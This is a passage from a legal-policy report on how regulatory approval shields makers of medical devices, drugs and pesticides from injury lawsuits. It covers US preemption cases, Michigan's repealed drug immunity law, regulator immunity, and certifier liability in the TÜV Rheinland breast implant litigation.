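On 14 October 2010, the day before the Eighth Circuit ruled, Medtronic (2010) announced that it would pay $268 million to settle all pending American claims, without admitting liability. It still faced appeals in federal and state courts, and in 2009 Congress had considered a bill to undo *Riegel*. The bill failed. *Medtech Product Liability in 2010* (2011), by Faegre Drinker, a law firm that defends manufacturers, counted more than 8,000 Sprint Fidelis claims that *Riegel* and *Twombly* had extinguished. If that many people shared the money, they received an average of about $33,500 before legal fees and required repayments to Medicare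 and Medicaid. The settlement covered only claims pending in October 2010, so it offered nothing to patients whose leads cracked later.

### DePuy's ASR hip

DePuy's ASR was an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved in a metal cup. Friction between them could release cobalt and chromium into the surrounding tissue and blood. About 93,000 people worldwide received one between 2003 and 2010, according to *Living with a recalled implant*, a study of patients' experiences. Roughly a third of them were in the United States, where the FDA had cleared the main version through the 510(k) route without requiring a clinical trial.

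*Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* cites Australian data showing that surgeons had to replace 10.9% of one version of DePuy's ASR hip implant within five years, against 4% of comparable implants. DePuy recalled the product in August 2010 after new figures from the British joint registry.

Because the FDA had only cleared the hip, not approved it, patients could sue and their lawyers could demand DePuy's records. In an internal document from 2011, DePuy estimated that 40% of the hips would fail within five years, the New York Times reported (*DePuy Orthopaedics Announces Multibillion Dollar Settlement in ASR Hip Cases*). In March 2013 a Los Angeles jury awarded one patient more than $8 million. A Chicago jury found for DePuy the following month, so the company could still win on the facts.

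In November 2013 DePuy (2013) agreed to a settlement for patients who had already had the hip replaced. It valued the deal at about $2.5 billion, assuming 8,000 patients would take part. According to the Settlement Oversight Committee's *ASR Settlement* (2013), the base payment was $250,000 per hip, and a separate fund covered complications such as strokes and infections. DePuy reduced the base payment for patients who had kept the hip for more than five years, smoked, were very overweight or were over 70. The figures included lawyers' fees, so a patient without a lawyer received 71% of them. The settlement also dealt with health insurers' claims for the replacement surgery at no extra cost to the patient.

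| | Sprint Fidelis lead | ASR hip |
|---|---|---|
| FDA route | Premarket approval, by supplement | 510(k) clearance |
| Implanted | More than 250,000 | About 93,000 worldwide |
| Recall | October 2007 | August 2010 |
| Lawsuits | Mostly dismissed before patients saw the company's files | Went ahead, with trials in 2013 |
| Settlement | $268 million | About $2.5 billion |
| Average per claimant | About $33,500, if 8,000 shared it | About $312,500, if 8,000 took part |

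The averages differ by a factor of nine, but the shield did not cause all of that difference. Every ASR claimant in the settlement had undergone a second hip operation. Many Sprint Fidelis claimants had a lead that might crack but had not yet cracked, and a jury would have awarded them much less. Defibrillator claims had also been settling for modest sums before *Riegel*. In late 2007 Boston Scientific agreed to pay up to $240 million for as many as 8,550 claims over its Guidant defibrillators, or about $28,000 each. However, several appeals courts had already accepted the preemption argument by then, and the company could use those rulings to bargain for a lower settlement.

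The effect is clearer for individual patients than for averages. Patients whose Sprint Fidelis lead had given them repeated false shocks, and the families of patients who had died, had as little bargaining power as patients whose leads were intact. Unlike ASR patients, they could not refuse the settlement and take their case to a jury. Whether Medtronic had hidden the failures from the FDA was never examined at trial.

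A point in favour of the American device rules is that they give stronger protection from lawsuits after a more thorough review, and no immunity after a quick comparison with an older product. California's March 2025 text of SB 813 did not distinguish between thorough and quick reviews. Still, tying protection to the type of review has limits, because reviewers missed the cracks in the Sprint Fidelis even though it went through full approval.

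### Drugs: the brand and the generic

The 1976 preemption clause covers only devices. Federal law has no such clause for prescription drugs, so drug makers have had to argue that they could not obey both the FDA and state injury law. Whether this argument works depends on who is allowed to change the label.

Diana Levine, a musician from Vermont, went to a clinic in 2000 with a migraine and nausea. A clinician injected Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth, by IV push. The drug reached an artery, gangrene set in, and surgeons amputated her hand and then her forearm. The label warned of gangrene but did not tell clinicians to use a slower drip, which was much safer. Wyeth knew of at least 20 earlier amputations. A jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the trial judge reduced to account for her settlement with the clinic.

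Wyeth argued that the FDA had approved its label and that it could not change the label to satisfy a jury. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. An FDA rule lets the maker of a brand-name drug strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterwards, so Wyeth could have complied with both federal and state law. To escape liability, it needed "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the change. The majority also noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor some 11,000 drugs, and that the maker usually learns of new dangers first.

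In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) the Court defined clear evidence as proof that the maker fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA told the maker it would not approve the change. A drug company that wants protection therefore has to prove its own candour, whereas *Buckman* bars a patient with a defective device from even alleging that the company lied to the FDA.

Generic drugs follow a different rule. Under a 1984 law, a generic can reach the market without repeating the clinical trials, and in return it must carry the same label as the brand-name drug. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy took generic versions of Reglan, a stomach drug, for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe, often permanent disorder that causes involuntary movements. By some estimates, up to 29% of patients who took the drug for years developed the disorder. Mensing and Demahy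 claimed that the manufacturers should have warned of this risk.

In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) the Court ruled against them by five votes to four. A generic maker may not strengthen its label on its own. It could have asked the FDA to require a stronger warning on every version, but the majority held that a company cannot be at fault for failing to do something that needs the government's permission. Justice Clarence Thomas conceded that the outcome made little sense from the patients' point of view, because they could have sued under *Wyeth* if they had taken the brand-name drug. He acknowledged "the unfortunate hand that federal drug regulation has dealt" them and said that only Congress or the FDA could change the rules.

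Karen Bartlett lost a larger sum two years later. In 2004 her doctor in New Hampshire prescribed Clinoril for shoulder pain, and the pharmacist gave her sulindac, a generic version made by Mutual Pharmaceutical. She developed toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction that destroyed about two-thirds of her skin. She spent months in an induced coma, had 12 eye operations and was left nearly blind. A jury found the drug unreasonably dangerous and awarded her more than $21 million.

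Bartlett's claim was about the drug's design, because the trial judge had dismissed her claim about the warning after her doctor admitted he had not read it. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the Supreme Court decided, again by five to four, that the design claim still depended on the label. Mutual could not change the molecule, so it could make the product safer under New Hampshire law only by strengthening the warning, which federal law forbade. The appeals court had said that Mutual could simply have stopped selling sulindac. The majority rejected that argument because it would mean no company could ever show that state and federal law conflicted, and Bartlett received nothing from the verdict.

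The two decisions affect most drugs Americans take, since generics fill roughly nine in ten prescriptions. Pharmacists commonly substitute generics for brand-name drugs under state law, and insurers encourage it. Patients rarely know that the switch changes their legal rights. A brand-name maker that can be sued has a reason to watch for new side effects and update its label. But once generics have taken most of the sales, it may lose interest or leave the market, and then no company that can change the label has much to lose by not updating it.

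Some patients have found other ways to sue. Some courts still allow claims against generic makers that fail to copy an improved brand label. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that a brand-name maker, having written the label, may be liable to patients who relied on it when taking the generic, but most states reject this. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic makers strengthen their own warnings, which would have revived many claims. Manufacturers objected that this would be costly and could lead to conflicting labels, and the agency withdrew the proposal in 2018.

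### Roundup and *Monsanto v. Durnell*

John Durnell used Roundup, Monsanto's weedkiller, for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued in Missouri, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed by a vote of seven to two.

Federal pesticide law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to approve a pesticide's label and bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The EPA has registered Roundup since 1974 and has consistently found that its active ingredient, glyphosate, is not likely to cause cancer. According to Hjelmaas in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh applied *Riegel* in his majority opinion. He reasoned that a manufacturer may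 not change an approved label without permission, so the label is itself the federal requirement, and a verdict demanding a cancer warning adds to it.

Durnell had argued that Missouri law required only adequate warnings, as the federal ban on misleading labels does. An earlier case, *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), had allowed state claims that match that ban. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, whose dissent Justice Neil Gorsuch joined, agreed with Durnell. Under the pesticide law, registration is no defence to a charge of misbranding, so in her view an approved label could still be unlawful. The majority read this provision as only letting the EPA bring its own cases. Jackson wrote that the decision left Durnell "without a remedy for the significant harms he has suffered", according to KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026).

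*Durnell* is an easier case for preemption than the Sprint Fidelis litigation. The EPA had repeatedly examined the alleged danger, and regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agreed with it. The main dissent among scientific bodies came from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen in 2015. Geistfeld's test, under which preemption depends on whether the regulator actually decided the question, would favour Monsanto. The National Law Review's *SCOTUS* reads the holding as applying "at least where EPA has affirmatively evaluated the risk", which leaves open whether it covers new dangers the agency has never considered.

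The majority was confident that federal law could deal with new evidence, citing the manufacturers' duty to report, the EPA's power to monitor products and the public's right to petition the agency. The Sprint Fidelis case gives some reason to doubt this. If the patients' allegations were true, the manufacturer was late in filing the reports that the system depended on.

Dechert, a law firm, expects companies to rely on the Roundup ruling in lawsuits over over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods, because the federal laws on these products have similar preemption clauses. The ruling does not affect brand-name prescription drugs, because the federal law on them has no such clause. It is also narrower than *Riegel* in one way, since the pesticide clause covers only labelling and packaging. In *Bates* the Court said that the clause does not cover claims about a pesticide's design, manufacture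 or testing. A Roundup user could still argue that the product itself was defective, though this is harder to prove when regulators around the world consider it safe.

Failure to warn was the main claim in tens of thousands of Roundup cases, and Monsanto's owner, Bayer, now has strong grounds to have those claims dismissed. A separate class action in Missouri had already led to a proposed settlement of $7.25 billion. By July 2026 a judge had given the settlement preliminary approval, a hearing was set for 19 August, and people were still filing new claims (The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026)).

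## What happened when Michigan made federal approval a complete defence for drug makers?

*Wyeth v. Levine* confirmed that patients in most states can sue the maker of a brand-name drug even if the FDA approved its label. Patients in Michigan could not, because a 1995 state law declared that an FDA-approved drug was not defective. Until the law's repeal took effect in 2024, no other state gave drug makers such complete protection. The Michigan law is the closest precedent for a statute that gives immunity to makers of certified products.

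### What the statute said

Before 1995 Michigan followed the ordinary rule that compliance with regulations is only evidence in a maker's favour. The legislature changed this as part of a larger package of limits on injury lawsuits. A staff analysis, the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate S.B. 410* (2024), records the backers' arguments that lawsuits left companies less money for research, held back newer and safer drugs, and raised insurance premiums. Opponents replied that Michigan already capped some damages and that the number of product cases was falling.

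Under the new clause, an approved drug "is not defective or unreasonably dangerous, and the manufacturer or seller is not liable". This applies only if the FDA approved the drug as safe and effective, and the drug and its label matched that approval when they left the company's control.

A company lost the protection if it bribed an FDA official or employee to obtain or keep approval. It also lost the protection if it intentionally withheld or misrepresented information it had to give the FDA, but only if accurate information would have led the agency to refuse or withdraw approval. Patients relying on this second exception therefore had to prove both the deception and its effect on the FDA's decision.

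The law also did not protect makers who sold a drug after the FDA had ordered it off the market or withdrawn its approval. This exception helped few patients, because a maker could withdraw a dangerous drug before the agency ordered it to. The makers of Duract, Rezulin, Raptiva and Vioxx, the drugs in the main Michigan cases, all did so, though Rezulin's maker apparently acted at the FDA's request.

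Patients who blamed diet drugs for their injuries argued that the legislature had unlawfully handed its power to a federal agency. The Michigan Court of Appeals agreed, but the Michigan Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Judith H Robards v Joyce E Kaferle MD* (2003), better known as *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham*. The court compared FDA approval to the time of day or the weight of a pound. It reasoned that a legislature may attach consequences to facts that an outside body establishes for its own purposes, and that the FDA does not approve drugs with Michigan injury law in mind. The company therefore had "an absolute defense".

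The comparison is weak because approving a drug means judging whether its benefits justify its risks, largely on the company's own evidence. The reasoning would also apply less well to a private certifier whose role the shield law had created.

### Who could find that the FDA had been deceived?

In September 1997 Julia Garcia's doctor prescribed Duract, a painkiller the FDA had approved earlier that year, for her neck and shoulder pain. Her liver failed, and she needed a transplant. Garcia had no evidence that the maker, Wyeth-Ayerst, had lied to the FDA, so her lawyers challenged Michigan's immunity statute itself. They argued that *Buckman*, which bars state-law claims of fraud on the FDA, had made the statute's exceptions for fraud and bribery unenforceable, and that courts should therefore strike down the immunity too.

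The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three nearby states, accepted part of this argument in *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (2004), but Garcia still lost. The court held that a state court could not decide for itself whether a company had deceived or bribed the FDA, so a patient could use the exceptions only by relying on a federal finding. The judges concluded that the legislature would have preferred immunity with weakened exceptions to no immunity if it had known this, because it had been worried about the cost and supply of drugs. They added that the federal government could still prosecute fraud, though a prosecution would not have paid for Garcia's care.

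Two years later a court in New York reached the opposite conclusion about the same statute. Michigan patients had sued Warner-Lambert in Michigan and California, and the federal courts had moved the cases to New York. The suits concerned Rezulin, a diabetes drug that the FDA approved in 1997. The company changed the drug's label four times after reports of liver damage and withdrew it in March 2000.

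In *Desiano v. Warner-Lambert & Co* (2006), Judge Guido Calabresi, writing for the Second Circuit, distinguished the Rezulin patients from the plaintiffs in *Buckman*, whose whole case was that a company had lied to the FDA. The Rezulin patients claimed that the maker had breached its ordinary duties to them, for example by designing the drug badly. Fraud came up only because the company had invoked a defence that Michigan had created. States had long governed claims for breach of such duties, and Calabresi would not assume that Congress had meant to abolish them without saying so.

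Calabresi also answered the worry that companies would bury the FDA in documents. Juries in ordinary drug cases can already hear evidence that a company misled the agency, so the Michigan exception gave companies little extra reason to over-report. His argument is persuasive and exposes a weakness in *Garcia*, which left drug makers with broader immunity than the Michigan legislature had written.

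Warner-Lambert appealed to the US Supreme Court with the federal government's support. Chief Justice John Roberts took no part in *Warner-Lambert Co. v. Kent* (2008), and the other eight justices divided evenly on 3 March 2008. The tie left the lower court's decision in place but set no precedent. According to Zieve (2008), in *U.S. Supreme Court Ruling in Pre-emption Case Victory for Rezulin Patients*, the case involved 18 patients, all with very serious liver damage, who could now hope for compensation.

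Patients in Michigan's own federal courts still had to satisfy *Garcia*. Four lawsuits over Raptiva, a psoriasis drug that suppresses part of the immune system, show how hard this was. Vicki Marsh developed viral meningitis and a collapsed lung, two other patients developed lymphoma, and a fourth died of kidney and liver failure. To avoid alleging fraud, their lawyers argued that Raptiva no longer complied with its approval because Genentech, its maker, had not reported new safety information as it had promised on its FDA application form.

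In *Marsh v. Genentech* (2012), the Sixth Circuit rejected the argument that Genentech lost the defence by failing to report to the FDA. The defence depended on whether the drug and its label complied, and Marsh did not claim that her dose or its label differed from what the FDA had approved. The court also reasoned that it would be doing the FDA's work if it judged Genentech's reports. *Wyeth v. Levine* did not help Marsh because Michigan law, not federal law, blocked her claim. The claim could have gone ahead if the FDA itself had found that Genentech failed to report.

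In practice, a Michigan patient depended on the agency to discover that it had been deceived and to formally say so. Supporters of repeal argued that the government had reason to hold back, because a fraud conviction would stop a manufacturer from selling to Medicare and Medicaid. They offered no figures on how often the government held back, but nobody in the Duract or Raptiva cases had a federal finding of fraud.

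### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999 for osteoarthritis, acute pain and menstrual pain. Later trials and independent studies found more heart attacks among people who took it. Michigan's attorney general alleged that Merck knew of the link as early as 2000 and concealed or misrepresented the trial data. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after its own research showed that the drug doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke, according to Legal News (2011).

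By November 2007, Merck faced injury suits on behalf of 47,000 people, according to the Associated Press's *Vioxx settlement costs Merck $4.85-billion* (2007). That month Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle the heart attack and stroke claims. Pink Sheet's *Merck's Novel Vioxx Settlement May Set Standard To Resolve Litigation* put the number of these claims at 45,000 to 50,000, which makes the average about $100,000 per claim. Individual payments depended on the severity of the injury, the patient's use of Vioxx and other risk factors, such as smoking.

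Accounts differ on whether Michigan patients benefited from the settlement. Fierce Pharma's *Michigan consumers fight drug-suit ban* reported that no one in the state did. But in December 2007 Insurance Journal reported that more than 1,000 Michigan residents might receive a share, including some who had risked suing in New Jersey, where Merck was based. The second account is more detailed and more credible. Michigan had about one in thirty Americans, so a proportionate share of the 47,000 claimants would have been nearly 1,600. By these rough figures, the law kept out many patients, but far from all.

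The settlement's deadline probably caused much of the harm. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, which handled the federal cases, claimants had to have sued, or agreed with Merck to suspend the time limit for suing, before the company announced the deal. More than 99.5% of eligible claimants joined. A Michigan patient who had read the statute, concluded that a lawsuit was hopeless and taken no action could not join afterwards.

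Suing in another state did not reliably avoid Michigan's law, because courts often apply the law of the place where the patient lives and was injured. In the Rezulin litigation, the trial judge found "no serious argument" for applying Californian law to Michigan patients who had sued in California. Michigan men who said that Risperdal, an antipsychotic, had made them grow breasts also lost their claims, so they missed out on a settlement worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The Vioxx claimants may have done better because companies sometimes pay for claims they could have defeated in order to end a mass litigation.

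### Claims by people who had never been injured

The immunity also covered claims that had little to do with injury. One Vioxx user who had suffered no heart problem sued Merck for fraud, seeking a refund and the cost of a medical consultation that Merck and the FDA had recommended when the drug was withdrawn. In 2006 the Michigan Court of Appeals held that money is property, so his claim was a product liability claim for damage to property, which the statute barred.

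The state itself lost on the same reasoning. Its attorney general sued Merck for more than $20 million that Michigan's Medicaid programme had spent on Vioxx, arguing that the programme would have paid less if Merck had told the truth. The Michigan Court of Appeals threw out the suit in *Attorney General v Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp* (2011). The statute defined a product liability action as one over death, injury or property damage resulting from a product's "production", and defined production to include marketing and advertising. The judges said that if the outcome was wrong, the legislature would have to change the law.

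That October the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear the case, over the objection of its three Democratic justices. Justice Marilyn Kelly wrote that this was not a product liability case, because nobody claimed a physical injury. In 2020 courts relied on the same immunity to dismiss claims over opioid painkillers by a later state attorney general and by Monroe County. The county's claims included fraudulent marketing.

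Courts set some limits on this defence. When a woman died after using a patch that releases the painkiller fentanyl through the skin, her estate claimed the patch had delivered too much of the drug too fast. The trial judge treated the release mechanism as part of an immune drug, but a divided appeals court narrowed the protection, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Narrows Scope of Drug Manufacturers Immunity in Michigan*.

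### Did the law bring jobs or cheaper drugs?

Lawmakers meant the law to help make Michigan more attractive to drug makers, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court won't hear drugmaker immunity challenge* (2011). There is little sign that it did. The legislature's 2024 analysis covers almost three decades but contains no figures on jobs, research spending, insurance premiums or drug prices. The argument for the law in that analysis is that FDA review is rigorous.

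The law's design also made such benefits unlikely. A company in New Jersey had the same protection against lawsuits by Michigan patients as a company in Detroit, and patients in the other 49 states could still sue the Detroit company. Moving to Michigan therefore gave a drug maker no extra legal protection. Any savings on lawsuits came from a state with about 3% of the country's population, too small a share to have much effect on national prices or research budgets.

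### The repeal

Consumer groups petitioned for repeal after the Vioxx settlement, but a state Senate spokesman said the Senate was too busy with the budget and taxes. Democratic senators introduced repeal bills in 2017 and 2019, and both died in committee.

Supporters of the law argued that the FDA knew more about drug safety than any jury. The Federalist Society's *State-Level Protection for Good-Faith Pharmaceutical Manufacturers* (2006) called it common sense that such decisions be made by the agency "rather than by judges or juries hearing tort cases". Supporters of repeal replied that lawsuits reveal dangers that clinical trials before approval miss. Their argument was the stronger one in the case of Vioxx, because most of the evidence of heart attacks came after approval, though Merck's own research, rather than a lawsuit, led to the withdrawal.

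In 2023 opponents of full repeal suggested a compromise in which approval would create only a rebuttable presumption that a drug was safe. The legislature removed the immunity instead, and Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed the bill on 7 December 2023. Attorney General Dana Nessel said the repeal was "never about opening the floodgates of litigation" but about putting residents on an equal footing with people elsewhere (Michigan Attorney General's Office, *AG Nessel Celebrates Bill Signing for Drug Immunity Repeal*, 2023).

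The opponents still got much of what they asked for. Faegre Drinker's *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity Provision* notes that a general rebuttable presumption that the maker is not liable remains in force, as do caps on damages for non-financial losses such as pain. Michigan has moved from a complete defence to something closer to the Texas presumption that protected Honda.

The repeal took effect on 13 February 2024. The law firm Faegre Drinker considers it probably not retroactive, and the legislature's staff say that people harmed while the immunity was in force cannot bring new claims. On the staff's reading, a patient injured by a drug in January 2024 still cannot sue its maker. After the Grenfell Tower fire, the UK Parliament instead let owners sue over cladding installed up to 30 years earlier.

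## If the maker is shielded, who else can pay the victims?

When Michigan made drug makers immune, it set up no other source of compensation. People injured by a shielded product might seek compensation from the regulator that approved it, the private body that certified it, or a public fund. American law largely protects the regulator. Private certifiers sometimes have to pay. French courts have held the German company TÜV Rheinland liable to thousands of women over faulty breast implants, but more than 15 years after the scandal broke, the courts were still deciding the final amounts. One American compensation fund has paid about $5 billion to people injured by vaccines, and another had paid about $6.5 million by 2024.

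### The regulator

Under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, people can sue the United States for the carelessness of its employees, much as they could sue a private employer. The exception that matters most for certification covers any "discretionary function or duty" of a federal agency. It applies "whether or not the discretion involved be abused", so it protects even bad decisions.

*United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) applied this exception to the FAA. A fire had broken out in a lavatory of a Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The crew managed to land, but smoke and toxic gases killed most of the passengers. Their families and the airline argued that the FAA's predecessor should not have certified the aircraft, because the lavatory's waste bin could not contain a fire as the rules required. The Supreme Court heard the case together with one about an air taxi that had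 caught fire in flight and crashed, killing everyone on board. In that case, a trial judge had already found that the installation of a cabin heater broke FAA rules and that the government had been negligent in certifying it.

The Court ruled unanimously for the government in both cases, holding that the FAA's duty was "to promote safety in air transportation, not to insure it". The FAA had fewer than 400 engineers, so it left testing to manufacturers, relied heavily on their employees and checked samples of the work. The justices saw this as a policy choice that balanced safety against staff and money, and thought Congress had not wanted judges to second-guess such choices in injury suits. The same protection covered the employees who carried out the spot checks.

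Nothing in the records suggested that anyone acting for the government had ever examined the bin or the heater. This helped the government, because the families could then argue only that the FAA had checked too little, and the Court had ruled that the FAA could decide how much to check. Families of the 737 MAX victims would probably have lost for the same reason if they had sued the FAA for leaving so much of the work on MCAS to Boeing's staff.

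Four years later the Court found a limit to this immunity. In May 1979 Kevan Berkovitz, aged two months, swallowed a dose of Orimune, a polio vaccine made by Lederle Laboratories. Within a month he had polio, which left him almost completely paralysed and dependent on a respirator. His family sued the government for licensing the vaccine and releasing the batch his dose came from. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States*, the government argued that licensing a vaccine was indistinguishable from certifying an aircraft, and that the exception covered negligence in any safety programme of this kind.

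In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument and set out a two-step test. A court first asks whether the official had any choice. If a statute, regulation or agency policy dictated what to do, the official had no discretion, so the exception does not apply. If the official did have a choice, the court asks whether it involved a judgement of public policy, such as weighing safety against cost.

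The family alleged that the agency had licensed Orimune without first receiving safety data that the regulations required. Under the test, this claim could go ahead because officials had no power to skip that step. The claim could also go ahead if the agency had never decided whether the vaccine met the standards. If the agency had decided wrongly, whether the claim could go ahead depended on whether officials were exercising policy judgement when they compared the vaccine with the standards, and the Court left that question to the trial judge.

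The regulations on batches let the agency choose what to test, as the FAA could. But the family alleged that the agency had adopted a policy of testing every batch and blocking any that failed, and had then knowingly released a bad one. The Court ruled only that the suit could go ahead if the policy left officials no choice, and the family still had to prove its allegations.

*Berkovitz* has done little to help people suing over aircraft. In *Holbrook v. United States* (2012), a federal appeals court again held that the exception covered an FAA inspector's certification of an aircraft.

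Victims' chances of recovering from the government would therefore depend heavily on the wording of the AI statute. If it required a federal agency to obtain a developer's test results before issuing a certificate, victims might be able to sue if the agency didn't. If it only allowed the agency to ask for them, victims would probably lose. An agency can also reduce its exposure to lawsuits by giving its staff few fixed instructions, which is a poor incentive for a safety regulator. Claims under the Federal Tort Claims Act are decided without a jury, and successful claimants cannot receive punitive damages.

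### The certifier: TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

In the European Union, private companies often make findings that a government agency would make in the United States. Before a manufacturer can sell a high-risk medical device, it must hire a notified body, a company that a member state has authorised to assess the manufacturer's quality controls and design file. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product. From 1997 to 2010, TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants.

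PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV always announced its audits. Before each one, PIP switched production to the approved gel and hid the evidence of the industrial silicone, according to *Haftung der vom Hersteller fehlerhafter Silikonbrustimplantate beauftragten Benannten Stelle gegenüber Patientinnen* (2020), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. By then, an estimated 300,000 women in 65 countries had received the implants, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*. Gen Re, a reinsurer, puts the number of potential claimants above 400,000.

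PIP went into liquidation, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was sentenced to four years in prison for fraud. Allianz insured the company, but only for damage that occurred in France. Neumann's *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz* explains that in 2020 the EU's highest court held that this limit was not discrimination by nationality. The certifier was therefore the only company left with money for most of the women.

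TÜV Rheinland has a serious defence. In its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the company maintains that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished implants, and that PIP systematically deceived it. The French criminal courts agreed that TÜV was a victim of the fraud. TÜV suspended PIP's certificates as soon as the fraud came to light.

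Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered that PIP was not using approved silicone if it had checked the company's delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the rules required of a notified body. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to do its job. The Court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, and left the conditions for claiming damages from them to national law.

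Schmitt still lost when the Bundesgerichtshof dismissed her appeal that June. In 2020 the same court was more receptive to a health insurer that wanted TÜV to repay the €50,287 it had spent on corrective operations for 26 women. The judges refused to extend TÜV's contract with PIP to the patients, because PIP had hired TÜV to gain access to the market, not to protect the women. They added that patients could not have relied on TÜV's work because they did not know of it. But they held that the German medical devices law was meant to protect patients from failures by the notified body as well as by the maker, so a claim in tort was possible. They sent the case back to a lower court to consider what, if anything, TÜV had done wrong.

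### What the French courts made TÜV pay

In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable and ordered it to pay about 1,700 women an advance of €3,400 each, and TÜV paid €5.8 million. In 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found that the company had met its obligations (Le Quotidien du Médecin). The women faced having to repay the money until 2018, when France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the 2015 ruling and ordered a new hearing (Medical Xpress, 2018). At that hearing, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) held TÜV partly responsible but rejected many of the claims.

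In a separate and larger case, the Toulon court found in January 2017 that even the slightest unannounced inspection would have exposed the fraud. The appeal court in Aix, which had cleared TÜV in 2015, upheld this judgment in February 2021. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected claims from 6,205 whose documents did not show that they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021).

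The evidence against TÜV was in PIP's accounts. PIP had only one authorised supplier of gel, and DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) quotes the court on "the obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP had bought and the number of implants it had made. Schmitt had pointed to the same kind of records. The French finding is compatible with the EU ruling, because a notified body with access to accounts showing too little gel already has evidence that something is wrong.

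In May 2023 the Cour de cassation (2023) pointed out that PIP's purchases of approved gel had fallen to nothing in 2004, and that this justified a surprise visit. It faulted one appeal court for holding that TÜV's duty to make such visits began only in September 2006. In a companion case it faulted another for blaming TÜV for CE marks dating back to April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed the discrepancy in November 2004. The court upheld the finding of fault but reopened the question of which women it covered. Le Quotidien du Médecin could therefore fairly report that the rulings confirmed TÜV's liability for good, and TÜV could fairly stress that the court had quashed all or part of the judgments before it and sent the case to Lyon. According to *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025), the court held again in 2024 that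 the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections.

The sums have grown as courts have moved from advances to assessing each woman's injuries.

| Ruling | Women | Payment ordered for each | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toulon, 2013 | About 1,700 | €3,400 advance | Appeal court reversed it in 2015; highest court revived the case in 2018 |
| Aix-en-Provence, February 2021 | 13,456 | €3,000 advance | Highest court reviewed the 2021 appeal rulings in May 2023 and sent the case to Lyon |
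| Aix-en-Provence, February 2023 | 13 | €7,000 to over €37,000, average €16,555 | The women's lawyers expected it to serve as a benchmark |
| Toulon, January 2026 | 371 | €6,000 to €47,000, final | First of a series that the women's lawyer expected over two years |

The 2023 figures come from Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) and the 2026 figures from the Spanish news agency EFE. Both relied on the women's lawyers. If all 13,456 women in the large case received only the advance, TÜV would owe them about €40 million. TÜV is large enough to pay that, and its ability to pay mattered as much to the women as the rulings on fault.

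### A ship and a light aircraft

English courts have gone both ways on certifiers, and the difference depends largely on what the victim lost and who else could pay.

The certifier in *Marc Rich v. Bishop Rock* (1995) was a classification society, a body that inspects ships for their owners and for insurers. In 1986 the *Nicholas H*, carrying lead and zinc from South America to Europe, developed cracks in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. The society's surveyor first called for permanent repairs in dry dock, but the shipowner objected to the cost and the surveyor let the ship sail with temporary repairs. The ship sank within days. The cargo was worth about $6.2 million, but the law capped the shipowner's liability and the cargo owners recovered only $500,000. They sued the society for the rest.

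The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled four to one that the society owed the cargo owners no duty of care, even assuming that its surveyor had been negligent. Lord Steyn reasoned that international shipping rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who insured against it, and that a claim against the society would upset this arrangement and add another layer of insurance. He also thought that liability might make societies, which worked for the general safety of shipping, defensive and hesitant to survey the ships that most needed it.

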